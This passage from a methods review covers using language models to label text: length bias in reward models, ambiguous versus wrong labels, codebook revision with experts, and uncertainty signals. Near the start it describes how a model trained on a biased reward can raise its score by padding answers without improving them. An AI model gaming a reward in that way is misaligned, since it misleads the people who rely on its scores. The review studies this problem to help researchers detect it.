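where *r*A and *r*B are the two answers' reward scores. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and a grader picks the longer one 68.7% of the time, as in *PRIMEAPE*. To reproduce those choices, the reward model has to score the longer answer ln(0.687/0.313), or about 0.79, higher. The main model can then raise its reward by adding words without improving the answer. If the grader had chosen at random, each answer would have won half the time and the difference would be zero.

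Attempts to correct a bias toward long answers can overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested, but several newer models penalised long answers, and after some corrections, models scored short wrong answers above correct ones. These results cover only the reward models' scores, so they don't show how much training on those scores would change a model.

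Pombal and colleagues warn of a similar loop with self-preference, in which a model that grades its own training data scores higher on its own grading without getting better at the task. If the same grader also evaluates the finished model, the scores will rise and the error will stay hidden. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o mini both to clean its dataset and to measure harm, so the kinds of unsafe answers it tends to miss could have entered the dataset and gone unnoticed again in the results.

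*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of models for evaluation, though different families may still share training data and biases. Experts should also label a fresh sample of the trained model's answers. A grader may be much less accurate on these answers than it was on the old ones, because training favours answers that the grader overrates.

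## Telling an ambiguous item from a wrong label

A model's label can differ from the reference label because one of them is wrong or because both are defensible. Both can be defensible if the codebook doesn't cover the case, or if the text is unclear about the fact that decides the label. A new rule can settle a case the codebook doesn't cover, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from the text.

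The invented study of protests against a town council can illustrate all four possibilities. Its codebook defines a protest as ten or more people gathering in a public place to oppose a council decision.

| Why the labels differ | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | The model labels an article about a lone hunger striker as a protest | Checking the article against the definition |
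| The reference is wrong | The coder missed a last paragraph about forty residents blocking the town hall steps to stop a library closure | Rereading the article |
| The codebook doesn't cover the case | Fifteen residents fill the gallery of the council chamber to oppose a vote, and no rule states whether the gallery is a public place | A new rule |
| The text allows both readings | "Residents gathered outside as the council voted" leaves open whether they opposed the decision | Nothing in the article, though another source might help |

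Real codebooks leave similar gaps. In one task that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, annotators decided whether speeches at the United Nations treat climate change as a security issue. A speaker from the Maldives described it as a threat to the country's existence, and the annotators had to guess whether talk of survival was enough. In another, they decided whether British and Irish members of parliament were using emotive rhetoric. The codebook didn't settle whether routine thanks and praise count, and pairs of coders agreed on only 53% of the speeches.

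Other texts are themselves ambiguous. In an election experiment, a player campaigning for votes wrote that anyone offering more would "have to sacrifice themselves, which they won't". This could be an attack on the opponent or a defence of the player's own offer.

### Difficult items and ambiguous items

A difficult item has one right answer that many annotators miss. Suppose annotators must decide whether a medical record describes a known side effect of a drug the patient takes, and the record mentions a dry cough in a patient on lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Dry cough is a known side effect of lisinopril, so the answer is yes. Annotators without medical training might well disagree with each other, but their disagreement would not make "no" correct.

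Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate several causes of wrong labels by borrowing a model from survey research and psychology:

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here *Y*ᵢⱼₜ is the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t*, and μⱼ is the item's true value. The other terms are errors due to the item (β), the annotator's lasting tendencies (ρ) and passing lapses, caused by tiredness for example (σ). In their illustration, an annotator without medical expertise twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, which is a lasting error. The same annotator first accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it the next time, which is a lapse. Asking the same person twice can reveal lapses, and comparing people can reveal lasting differences. But β includes both difficulty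 and ambiguity, so the equation doesn't separate the two.

Having annotators recheck the items they disagree on can help tell an ambiguous item from a wrong label. In *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation*, Wu (2026) had two people label 14 linguistic features in 300 Chinese text excerpts. Each then rechecked the labels they disagreed on, without discussing them with the other. They resolved 163 of 237 disagreements about the type of word to the left of the target word, but none of the 130 about how far an expression has become a fixed word.

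Wu attributes the resolved disagreements to the strain of labelling 14 features at once, and the persistent ones to rules that are not specific enough. Disagreement on the second feature did not change at all, which suggests that each annotator was consistently applying their own rule. However, two people can also agree on a wrong answer, so a resolved disagreement does not guarantee a correct label.

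Another test is to ask specialists, because if they agree on items that divide everyone else, those items are probably difficult rather than ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues took the 20 texts that language models disagreed on most, from two tasks, and gave them to their five specialists. The specialists agreed only 60% of the time, compared with 93% on the clearest texts and 50% expected by chance. Their expertise didn't settle how to label these texts, though 20 is a small sample.

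Models can also disagree on items that have an expert answer. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled, and the models' majority label was less accurate where the models disagreed more. Disagreement is therefore useful for choosing items to review, but it doesn't show whether an item is ambiguous or only difficult.

### Do people and models disagree about the same texts?

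The full study by Nakamura and colleagues is the strongest evidence that recent models perform as well as careful human readers. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, and the three doctoral students used the same codebooks to answer one yes-or-no question about each text from the 14 political science studies.

To find out whether models struggle with the same texts as people, the researchers set aside one student's labels at a time. A text counted as clear if the other two students agreed on its label and as contested if they didn't. For each kind of text, the researchers measured how often each model's label matched the one set aside, and averaged the results over all three students.

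| Tasks | Match on clear texts | Match on contested texts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement (alpha above 0.4) | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Seven with lower human agreement (alpha below 0.4) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The models also disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the students. If *p* is the share of models that answer yes, 2*p*(1 − *p*) measures their disagreement, from 0 when all agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven more reliable tasks, this measure averaged 0.075 when the students were unanimous and 0.250 when they weren't. An 11–2 split among the 13 models gives about 0.26, so most models typically gave the same answer even on texts that divided the students. Unanimity among the models is therefore weak evidence that a text is clear.

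Overall agreement followed the same pattern. In the more reliable tasks, the average alpha was 0.61 among the students and between 0.47 and 0.64 between the students and each model except the oldest, Mistral 7B. In the less reliable tasks, alpha was 0.28 among the students and 0.29 to 0.44 between the students and those same models. Nakamura and colleagues argue that unclear texts and rules cause much of the disagreement for people and models alike, so the human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when the two differ. As evidence, they report that clarifying one codebook raised agreement among the students and between the students and most of the recent models.

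But difficult texts could produce the same pattern. Untrained people and models may struggle with the same passage even if a specialist would find one clear answer. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare models with trained expert coders. Specialists did check 40 texts, but this only partly makes up for the missing comparison.

A further test suggests that inexperience did play a part. The same students and models labelled 100 reports of political violence in Pakistan, using a detailed codebook with 12 categories. The students' average alpha with the original labels was 0.46, compared with 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the original labels are mostly right, many of the students' differences from them were mistakes. This result weakens the case for treating the students' disagreements as a measure of ambiguity.

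Another limitation is that Nakamura and colleagues reconstructed the 14 main codebooks from the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5. The reconstructions may lack rules that the original teams used, which would create extra ambiguity. However, human and model disagreements also tended to coincide in three additional studies with fuller codebooks written by other researchers, so the reconstruction can't fully explain this pattern.

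Equal agreement also doesn't show that people and models are equally good at measuring the concept. They may share a misreading or err in opposite directions. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models and two people labelled descriptions of rituals. The people tended to leave out features, such as singing in unison, while most models reported features that weren't there.

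Their results support a link between human disagreement and model error, with a correlation of 0.61 between human kappa and the models' F1 across six features. But on singing in unison, the two people had a kappa of 0.92, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of only 0.75. Kappa and F1 are different measures, but ambiguity can't explain many errors on a feature that people label so consistently. For dancing in unison, the best model's F1 and the human kappa were both 0.79. The seven models include two with only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and none is from late 2026, so the results don't show how large the gap is now.

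Wu compared two people with GPT-5.4 and found that features that were hard for the people were also hard for the model, with a correlation of 0.88. Across individual text excerpts, however, the correlation was 0.02, so the model's errors did not cluster in the excerpts on which the people disagreed. This seems to contradict Nakamura and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Wu scored GPT-5.4 only on labels where the two people eventually agreed. This leaves out the disputes they never resolved, which are the labels most likely to be ambiguous.

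People may also handle difficult texts better than models do. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, a study by Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025), experts rated people's labels above models' labels on difficult sentences and below them on easy ones. For a sentence about asking a voice assistant for the weather, models wrote labels like "weather forecast", while people wrote "functional usage" and "voice command". No codebook specified how abstract a label should be, so this is partly a disagreement about the task. The test also had only 15 sentences and used small, older models.

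### Splitting a model's error into two shares

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task when the labels have an order, such as the 0-to-2 scores for study goals. They distinguish adjacent errors, which are one step from the reference label (a 1 instead of a 2), from distant errors, which are two or more steps away (a 0 instead of a 2) and suggest a more serious misunderstanding.

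New annotators, who did not help make the reference labels, label a sample with the same instructions as the model. Let *h* be the rate at which they make one type of error and *m* the rate at which the model makes it. Then

task share = *m* × *h* / (*h* + *m*)

model share = *m* − task share

If the model makes adjacent errors on 20% of items and people make them on 10%, the task share is 0.20 × 0.10/0.30, or about 0.067, which leaves a model share of about 0.133. A separate calculation for distant errors gives two more shares, so the method divides the model's total error into four parts.

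The formula gives odd results when the model is as accurate as people, or more accurate. If both make errors on 10% of items, the task share and the model share are each 0.05. The formula therefore attributes half of the model's error to the model, even though careful people with the same instructions did no better. If the model's error rate falls to 5%, half the human rate, the formula still attributes a third of that error to the model.

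The formula also doesn't account for which items people and the model get wrong. Suppose that out of 100 items, the model mislabels 20 and people mislabel 10. The task share is 0.067 whether the model also mislabels all 10 of those items, which would suggest a shared difficulty, or none of them. Comparing the errors item by item would be more informative and need no additional labels.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four education tasks, including sorting learning objectives and judging the grammar of language learners' sentences. Two graduate students provided the human error rates. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on every task, and the model share fell, while the task share changed by less than one percentage point. Changing the prompting method also left the task share largely unchanged. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts reduce the model's own errors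 but not those caused by the task, and that the task share can indicate how much improvement to expect.

However, the formula itself keeps the task share nearly constant. If people make errors on 10% of items and switching to a better model lowers the model's error rate from 30% to 20%, the task share falls only from 7.5% to 6.7%, while the model share falls from 22.5% to 13.3%. The shares would change this way whatever caused the errors, so the experiment can't confirm the explanation or show how far a model can improve.

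The distinction between adjacent and distant errors may still be useful. In one task, annotators rated how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. The graduate students' errors were mostly adjacent, and optimising the prompt with 200 labelled examples substantially improved the model. In another task, classifying tutors' teaching moves, the graduate students' errors were mostly distant and better prompts helped little. A link between error type and the benefit of better prompts is a reasonable hypothesis, but it isn't established, because there were four tasks and the main human error rates come from only 20 items per task.

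### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a more direct way to separate errors from legitimate differences. Their annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has three steps:

1. Four annotators separately label each item and write a one-sentence reason for every label they choose. They may choose more than one label.
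2. At least a month later, they see all the labels and reasons without names and judge whether each reason makes sense. Their own are among them.
3. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it.

One text stated that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. The annotators had to decide whether the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5 follows from the text, contradicts it, or does neither. One chose "follows", one chose "contradicts", and two chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum. In the second round, the first two annotators rejected their own reasons, so only "neither" remained.

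The annotators gave 878 labels to 500 items, counting each label once per item. By this definition, 129 of them (15%) were errors. Removing those reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, but much of the variation remained. The items came from a collection that had already divided annotators, so ordinary datasets should have less variation.

The method depends on people admitting their mistakes. Someone may cling to a bad reason, or give up a defensible reading after seeing how others answered. In the newspaper example, two other annotators still accepted the reason for "contradicts" after its writer had rejected it. A similar check could help when a model's label differs from the reference label. Experts would judge the reasons for both labels without knowing which came from the model. They should check the reasons against the text and codebook, since a model can write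 a convincing reason for a wrong label.

Annotators' reasons can also reveal differences that their labels don't show. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators sometimes choose the same label for different reasons. They may then disagree on a later item where those reasons lead to different labels.

### When to keep disagreement as data

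Researchers use the term human label variation for differences between people's labels that have valid reasons. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces the history of this idea. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later showed that it can persist as more people label the same items. Perspectivism goes further and keeps the different judgements instead of reducing them to one label.

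Whether to keep a disagreement depends on what the researcher wants to measure. If coders disagree about a fact, such as whether ten people gathered outside a town hall, the researcher should look for the right answer or record that the article doesn't give one. When the question is whether readers find a comment offensive, the researcher is measuring their reactions. If 60% find it offensive and 40% don't, a single label of "offensive" leaves out that split. Chew and colleagues allow for this by letting the true value in their equation differ between annotators.

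A majority label can also hide who disagrees. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained on such labels may reproduce the majority's view, for example when a phrase is acceptable in some groups and offensive in others. The same problem affects the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two such datasets, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Yet many public datasets keep only one preference per comparison.

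But some disagreements are not worth keeping. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines the labels that three people gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two of them named at least one emotion for 1,593 and 1,369 passages, but the third did so for only 184. The annotation form had a separate option for "no emotion", so a blank could mean that the person had skipped the passage. Counting the third person's blanks as "no emotion" would create much disagreement that has nothing to do with the novel.

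Other disagreements came from overlapping emotions, or from annotators drawing the line between emotions in different places. Vote shares alone can't distinguish these cases. If half the annotators label a passage as sad, the passage may support two readings, or half the annotators may use "sad" more freely throughout the dataset. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also finds that annotators differ in how often they use each label. A dataset should therefore keep each person's labels under a consistent anonymous identifier. It should also record blanks separately from "none" and "can't tell".

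If the spread of opinion matters, an evaluation should compare the model's probabilities with that spread. One measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the share of people who chose each label and the probability the model gave it. If people split 60/40 and a model gives probabilities of 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A model that gives exactly 60% and 40% has a distance of zero, although both models would count as correct against the majority label.

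The best choice of training labels also depends on the goal. In earlier work, Öhman and Koufakou found that training on single labels can give a better F1, while training on vote shares gives probabilities closer to the spread of human judgements. But a few annotators give only a rough estimate of that spread. If opinion on an item is evenly divided between two labels, three randomly chosen people will all give the same label a quarter of the time.

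## Using expert time to repair the codebook

An expert can fix more items by adding a missing rule to the codebook than by correcting labels one at a time. In the invented protest study, the codebook had no rule on whether the gallery of the council chamber is a public place. If 300 of the 24,000 articles describe protests in the gallery, correcting their labels individually takes 300 decisions, while adding a sentence about the gallery takes one and lets the model relabel them all. This works only if the model follows written rules, which some models do poorly.

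Human coders can often manage with an incomplete codebook because they ask questions, such as whether strikes count as protests, discuss hard cases and remember what they decided. A model has only its prompt, and it usually returns a plausible label instead of asking a question. Halterman and Keith therefore worry that researchers who use models will be tempted to skip defining their concepts. Their examples include an earlier study of their own, which did not define "intervene" when it used a model to find cases where police failed to intervene.

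Tai and Li describe a codebook for classifying what national leaders say about European Union summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Independent coders who used the published codebook reached only about 0.43. Differences in care or skill may explain some of the gap, but the original team probably also relied on unwritten conventions. A model given only the published codebook would lack these conventions, as the independent coders did.

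### Three ways to get rules from experts

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* compares three ways for experts to help a model rewrite a codebook. The data are transcripts of online mathematics tutoring, and the codebook has 29 labels for what a tutor is doing, such as giving a hint, plus "none". Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates wrote an initial version by January 2026. They then spent six months labelling utterances separately, discussing their disagreements and revising the rules. The 4,032 labels they agreed on in those months became the test set. The task is hard even for these teachers, who first chose different labels for 336 of the 825 utterances they labelled while writing the initial version.

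The researchers went back to the January codebook and had six models from different companies label 6,595 other utterances with it. For each utterance, they measured disagreement as

*D* = −Σ *p*꜀ log₂ *p*꜀ / log₂ *n*

where *p*꜀ is the share of models that chose label *c* and *n* is the number of models. This is the entropy of the votes, scaled so that *D* is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. With six models, a 5–1 split gives 0.25, a 3–3 split 0.39 and a 2–2–2 split 0.61.

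Averaging *D* over the votes for a label shows which codebook entries cause the most trouble. The average was highest for "revoicing" (0.64) and lowest for telling a student that an answer is correct (0.19). Using models from different companies varied the labels more than having one model imitate different experts. When the researchers had one model imitate each expert in turn, the kappas between its sets of labels were about 0.68 to 0.90, compared with about 0.48 to 0.64 between different models imitating the same expert.

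The experts then helped in three ways, always in this order and with one to two weeks between them:

1. **Editing.** GPT-5.6 Sol drafted new codebook entries from the disputed utterances, and each expert corrected the drafts for six labels.
2. **Answering questions.** The same model looked for recurring confusions and wrote six questions about each label, such as how to treat a turn that does several things at once. Each expert answered 36 questions without seeing the transcripts.
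3. **Labelling with reasons.** Each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and wrote a reason for each choice, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol then revised the codebook, with instructions to take new rules only from the experts' reasons.

The six original models labelled the test set with each version of the codebook. The accuracy figures are averages over eight ways of combining the models' labels.

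| Codebook | Average time per expert | Entries open to revision | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version | – | – | 53.4 |
| Model's revision without experts | – | 30 | 53.1 |
| Experts' edits, other entries unchanged | 53 minutes | 12 | 52.0 |
| Experts' edits, model's revision of other entries | 53 minutes | 30 | 53.7 |
| Experts' answers, assigned labels only | 179 minutes | 12 | 55.2–58.0 |
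| Experts' answers, other labels they mentioned too | 179 minutes | 25 | 60.5 |
| Experts' labels with reasons | 169 minutes | 24 | 64.9 |
| Experts' own version after six months | about 300 hours | 30 | 57.8 |

The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate and include labelling thousands of utterances, so they are not a fair measure of the time spent on the codebook alone. Still, the gain from labelling with reasons is large. With only 120 expert judgements, it added 11.5 percentage points, or about 460 more correct labels in the test set. If the gain held over a million utterances, it would mean about 115,000 more correct labels.

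Editing probably failed because GPT-5.6 Sol lacked information about where the experts would draw the line between two labels. Its drafts were guesses, and a wrong guess can be hard to spot in a well-written rule. But an expert who labels an actual utterance has to choose one of the two labels.

Models were also poor substitutes for the experts' discussions. In a preliminary test, two copies of GPT-4o debated the experts' conflicting labels for the 336 disputed utterances and reached the experts' eventual label only about half the time. On a separate set of 586 utterances, two methods for improving prompts automatically, without expert labels, lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 48.7% and 51.2%.

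The improvement was largest where the models had disagreed most. Labelling with reasons raised F1 from 0.295 to 0.568 for the ten labels with the highest disagreement, and from 0.660 to 0.727 for the ten with the lowest. This supports sending disputed items to experts, but the researchers did not try 120 randomly chosen utterances, so the benefit of choosing disputed ones remains unknown.

Questions may still be useful early in a project. Both experts gave them the maximum score for revealing distinctions they had not considered, while labelling averaged 5.5. But both also gave questions the maximum score of 7 for mental effort, compared with an average of 3.5 for labelling.

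### Could a new team do this in three hours?

Both experts had finished the six-month project before they tried the three methods, and the reasons they wrote drew on what they had learned, so the result does not show that three hours of work can replace six months. They had also made the reference labels in the test set, so their reasons could pass on the conventions behind those labels. A team new to the data might write much less useful reasons.

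The experts also did the labelling last, after editing entries and answering questions, so practice may have helped. Comparing the winning version with the experts' own final codebook is somewhat unfair to the experts' codebook, because they wrote it for people, whereas a model wrote the winning version and other models applied it. When the experts changed a rule, they also did not revisit labels they had already agreed on, so their final rules may contradict some of the reference labels.

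The study involved only two experts and one project, so it can't show how well the method works elsewhere. But the gap between 53.7% for editing and 64.9% for labelling with reasons is large enough to make labelling disputed items a sensible first choice.

### Auditing a codebook

When a team already has reference labels, it can use the model's errors to find faulty rules. Tai and Li propose a five-step audit:

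1. **Find weak labels.** Have the model label a development sample, and calculate precision, recall and F1 for each label. Look for a label whose F1 is clearly the lowest or whose precision and recall are far apart.
2. **Locate the confusions.** Use a confusion matrix to see which other labels the model chooses instead.
3. **Find the cause.** Read five to ten of the affected texts alongside the rules. The model may have misapplied a clear rule, the reference labels may be wrong or inconsistent, or the rule may be unclear. The codebook may also lack a criterion that only a subject expert can supply.
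4. **Revise.** Change only the unclear rules, one at a time, and record the reason for each change.
5. **Test.** Compare the old and new codebooks on held-out items, which played no part in the first four steps.

A simple calculation gives the approximate number of held-out items needed. Suppose a new rule corrects *d* held-out items with a given label and breaks none. The gain divided by its standard error is then roughly √*d*. This ratio must be about 2.8 for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, so *d* must be about 8. If the fault affects 8% of the items with that label, the held-out set must contain about 100 of them.

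Tai and Li first audited the codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Llama-3.3-70B did worst on the category "other", with an F1 of 0.40 on the development sample, and put 30% of the true "other" reports under "assassination". The rule for "other" was mostly to use it when nothing else fit, while "assassination" applied whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds". An unexplained death could therefore count as an assassination even with no sign that the killer had singled out the victim.

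When a body is found, the revised entry for "assassination" requires evidence that the victim was deliberately targeted. The label "other" now covers reports with too little information about the attacker and the victim, as well as events that fit no other category, such as injuries from unexploded bombs.

Tai and Li left another weak label, government attacks on civilians, unchanged because the reference labels were inconsistent. Some reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts were labeled as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on combatants. Rewriting the rule to raise the score would have meant fitting it to these contradictions.

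The second audit covered the codebook for leaders' statements about summits. Llama overused "descriptive", the label for statements that give nobody credit or blame. Of the 70 statements it labelled descriptive, 29 had a different reference label. The cause was a contradiction between two rules. One classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while the other allowed statements about future actions to count as claiming credit. Under the revised rule, the label depends on whom the speaker credits, regardless of whether the action is past or future.

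The table shows F1 on the held-out items.

| Codebook | Label | Original rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| Political violence | Riot (entry unchanged) | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| Political violence | Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Political violence | Average of all 12 labels | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Summit statements | Credit sharing | 0.589 | 0.653 |
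| Summit statements | Credit claiming | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| Summit statements | Blame shifting | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| Summit statements | Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| Summit statements | Average of all 4 labels | 0.651 | 0.679 |

The average for political violence hardly moved, partly because F1 for attacks on civilians fell from about 0.47 to 0.40. A team that cares most about attacks on civilians might reasonably reject the new rules. The gain for "other" seems to come from the wording of the rules. When Tai and Li replaced all label names with codes, F1 for "other" on the development sample still rose, from 0.235 to 0.416.

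Fine-tuning did not fix the same fault. On the development sample, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a higher overall F1 than Llama with the revised codebook (0.784 against 0.748), but it scored only 0.232 for "other", compared with 0.569 for Llama. The comparison favours Llama because Tai and Li revised the codebook after studying errors on this sample, but the gap on "other" is very large.

### Clearer rules do not help every model

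Some repairs carry over to other models. With the new rules for political violence, Gemma-4-31B's held-out F1 rose by 0.052 for "other" and 0.080 for "riot". But Tai and Li also wrote a rule about shared credit to correct Gemma's errors on the summit statements, and it raised Gemma's F1 for credit sharing by 0.044 while lowering Llama's average F1 by 0.035. Gemma had been treating joint credit as self-credit. Llama had not been making this error, and it applied the new rule too broadly.

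Nakamura and colleagues found a similar split when they rewrote one of their 14 codebooks. The task was to decide whether passages from American officials' advice during Cold War crises discuss an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had clearer definitions, lists of what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, perhaps because they could not handle the longer instructions.

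The human improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the three coders had written the new rules and had labelled the same 100 texts before. The models had no such memory, so their improvement is better evidence that the new wording helped, though it also depends on the coders' new labels.

### When the rules fit the labels but not the concept

Each round of revision brings the model's labels closer to the reference labels, which may reflect one person's reading of the concept. In *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders rated how intimate people's messages to AI companion chatbots were, and gave the same label only 34.8% of the time. The researchers then used each coder's labels to improve a separate prompt for GPT-5.4-mini.

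| Labels used to improve the prompt | Match with coder A | Match with coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A's | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Coder B's | 51.4% | 71.4% |

The test used only 35 held-out messages, but the differences are large. Anyone who saw only coder A's labels would conclude that the first prompt was much better, although tuning had mainly fitted it to coder A's view of intimacy. Held-out items can't reveal this problem if the same person labelled both them and the tuning examples. The two coders should have worked out why they disagreed before anyone tuned a prompt.

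High agreement can also come from a rule that is easy to apply but misses the concept, as counting keywords does. Suppose the protest study adds a rule that an article without a crowd size never counts as reporting a protest. Coders and models would agree more often, but the count would omit every protest whose size the journalist left out. If small newspapers give crowd sizes less often, small towns would seem to have fewer protests than they do. For this reason, Nakamura and colleagues warn against forcing unclear texts into a category.

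Tai and Li accept that a higher F1 shows only that the model reproduces the reference labels better. They suggest having independent people apply both the old and new codebooks. This would show whether others can use the new rules consistently, but subject experts would still have to judge whether the rules express the concept. A useful safeguard from the tutoring study is to link every new rule to a reason an expert gave, so that a reviewer can reject rules that only raise the score.

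### Why later correction cannot mend an incomplete concept

Statistical methods can correct a model's errors by comparing its labels with expert labels on a random sample, but they assume that the expert labels are right. Halterman and Keith simulated what happens when experts faithfully follow a codebook that omits something important.

In the simulation, a researcher wants to know how peaceful protests affect an outcome such as the vote against the government. Each peaceful protest raises the outcome by 1, and each violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook excludes violent events from the definition of a protest. The incomplete one does not mention violence, so experts and models count violent events as protests. In each run, a model labels 10,000 documents, and experts also label 1,000 of them.

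With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates were right on average, and more accurate models made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates were wrong however accurate the model was. The size of the error follows from the simulation's settings. On average, 10,000 documents contain about 1,445 peaceful protests and 500 violent events. If all of them count as protests, the average effect is

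(1,445 × 1 + 500 × (−5)) / 1,945 ≈ −0.54

The true effect is +1, so the researcher would conclude that peaceful protests reduce the vote against the government when they increase it. This case is extreme because violence has a strong effect, and leaving out a detail that has little to do with the outcome would do less damage. But a better model or more expert labels would not help in either case, because they would only measure the wrong concept more precisely.

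Halterman and Keith suggest two tests of whether a codebook is complete. First, it should cover every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant. For protests, these include violence, crowd size and location. Second, two experts who work separately with only the codebook should reach nearly perfect agreement. The second test alone would not reveal the fault in the simulation, because the experts there apply the incomplete codebook without error and would agree on every document. Someone who knows the subject has to notice that the codebook doesn't mention violence.

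## Signals that a model's label may be wrong

An uncertainty score is a number that should be higher when a model's label is more likely to be wrong. A team that can check only some labels can start with those that have the highest scores. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model gives to its chosen label. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ideal score for its method of accepting labels is the true probability that a label is wrong. Nobody knows that probability, so any score used in practice is an approximation.

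A score ranks well if wrong labels usually score higher than right ones. It is calibrated if its values match actual error rates, so that 20% of the labels with a score of 0.2 are wrong. The table shows three scores for the same 100 labels, 20 of which are wrong.

| Score | Values | Wrong labels | Ranks well? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 for all 100 labels | 20 of 100 | No | Yes |
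| B | 0.01 for 60 labels, 0.05 for 40 | 0 of 60, 20 of 40 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.00 for 60 labels, 0.50 for 40 | 0 of 60, 20 of 40 | Yes | Yes |

Score A gives no reason to check one label before another. With Score B, all 20 errors fall among 40 labels, but its values, taken literally, imply about 3 errors.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for score A and 0.875 for B and C. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual error rates. It is 0 for A and C and about 0.19 for B.

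Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. With a small set of expert labels, a team could find that a 0.05 from score B really means 50%, and rescale the score to match. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so it can't fix score A, which ranks them poorly.

### Signals from a single model

A model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) can signal that its label may be wrong. Suppose the model gives "protest" a probability of 0.60 and "riot" 0.20, and spreads the other 0.20 over text that isn't a permitted label. Dividing by the total for the permitted labels gives "protest" 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The uncertainty score is one minus that, or 0.25. If a label has several tokens, its probability before the division is the product of theirs. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that the divided probability ranks errors better than the raw one,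 with AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates wrong labels from right ones, up to 33% higher on classification tasks.

A team can also ask the model whether its own label is true and read the probability of the answer "true". Without access to token probabilities, the team can ask the model for its confidence in the label, or run the same prompt several times and measure how often the label differs from the most common one.

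*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared these signals on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels each. The table gives averages for nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The last column is a rough conversion from AUROC. It assumes that 28% of labels are wrong, as in this study, and that the scores of right and wrong labels form bell curves of equal width.

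| Signal | Extra cost | AUROC | Calibration error | Errors caught by checking 20% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Small for short labels | 0.76 | 0.22 | 42% |
| Probability that the label is "true" | One short request | 0.74 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Confidence stated as a percentage | A few words of output | 0.66 | 0.21 | 33% |
| Confidence stated on a five-step scale | A few words of output | 0.64 | 0.15 | 31% |
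| Agreement over ten runs | Nine more runs | 0.57 | 0.25 | 25% |

Checking a random 20% of items would catch 20% of the errors, so ten runs add little for their price. The five-step scale is the best calibrated but ranks labels less accurately than token probabilities do, probably because so many labels tie on it. Token probabilities are poorly calibrated. Their calibration error is 0.22, not much better than the 0.28 that would result from treating every label as certain.

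Token probabilities take more computation when labels are long, because the model scores every label in full. Cook and Song scored only the tokens where labels diverge, which reduced the number of steps by 88% to 96% on the three largest label sets and gave similar results. Replacing the labels with single letters takes even less computation, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. The models in this comparison answered without reasoning first, so the figures may not apply to reasoning models.

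The most accurate model may not give the best warnings of wrong labels. Gemma 4 31B was right on about 80% of items and Qwen 3.5 9B on 75%, but Qwen had the highest AUROC, at 0.80.

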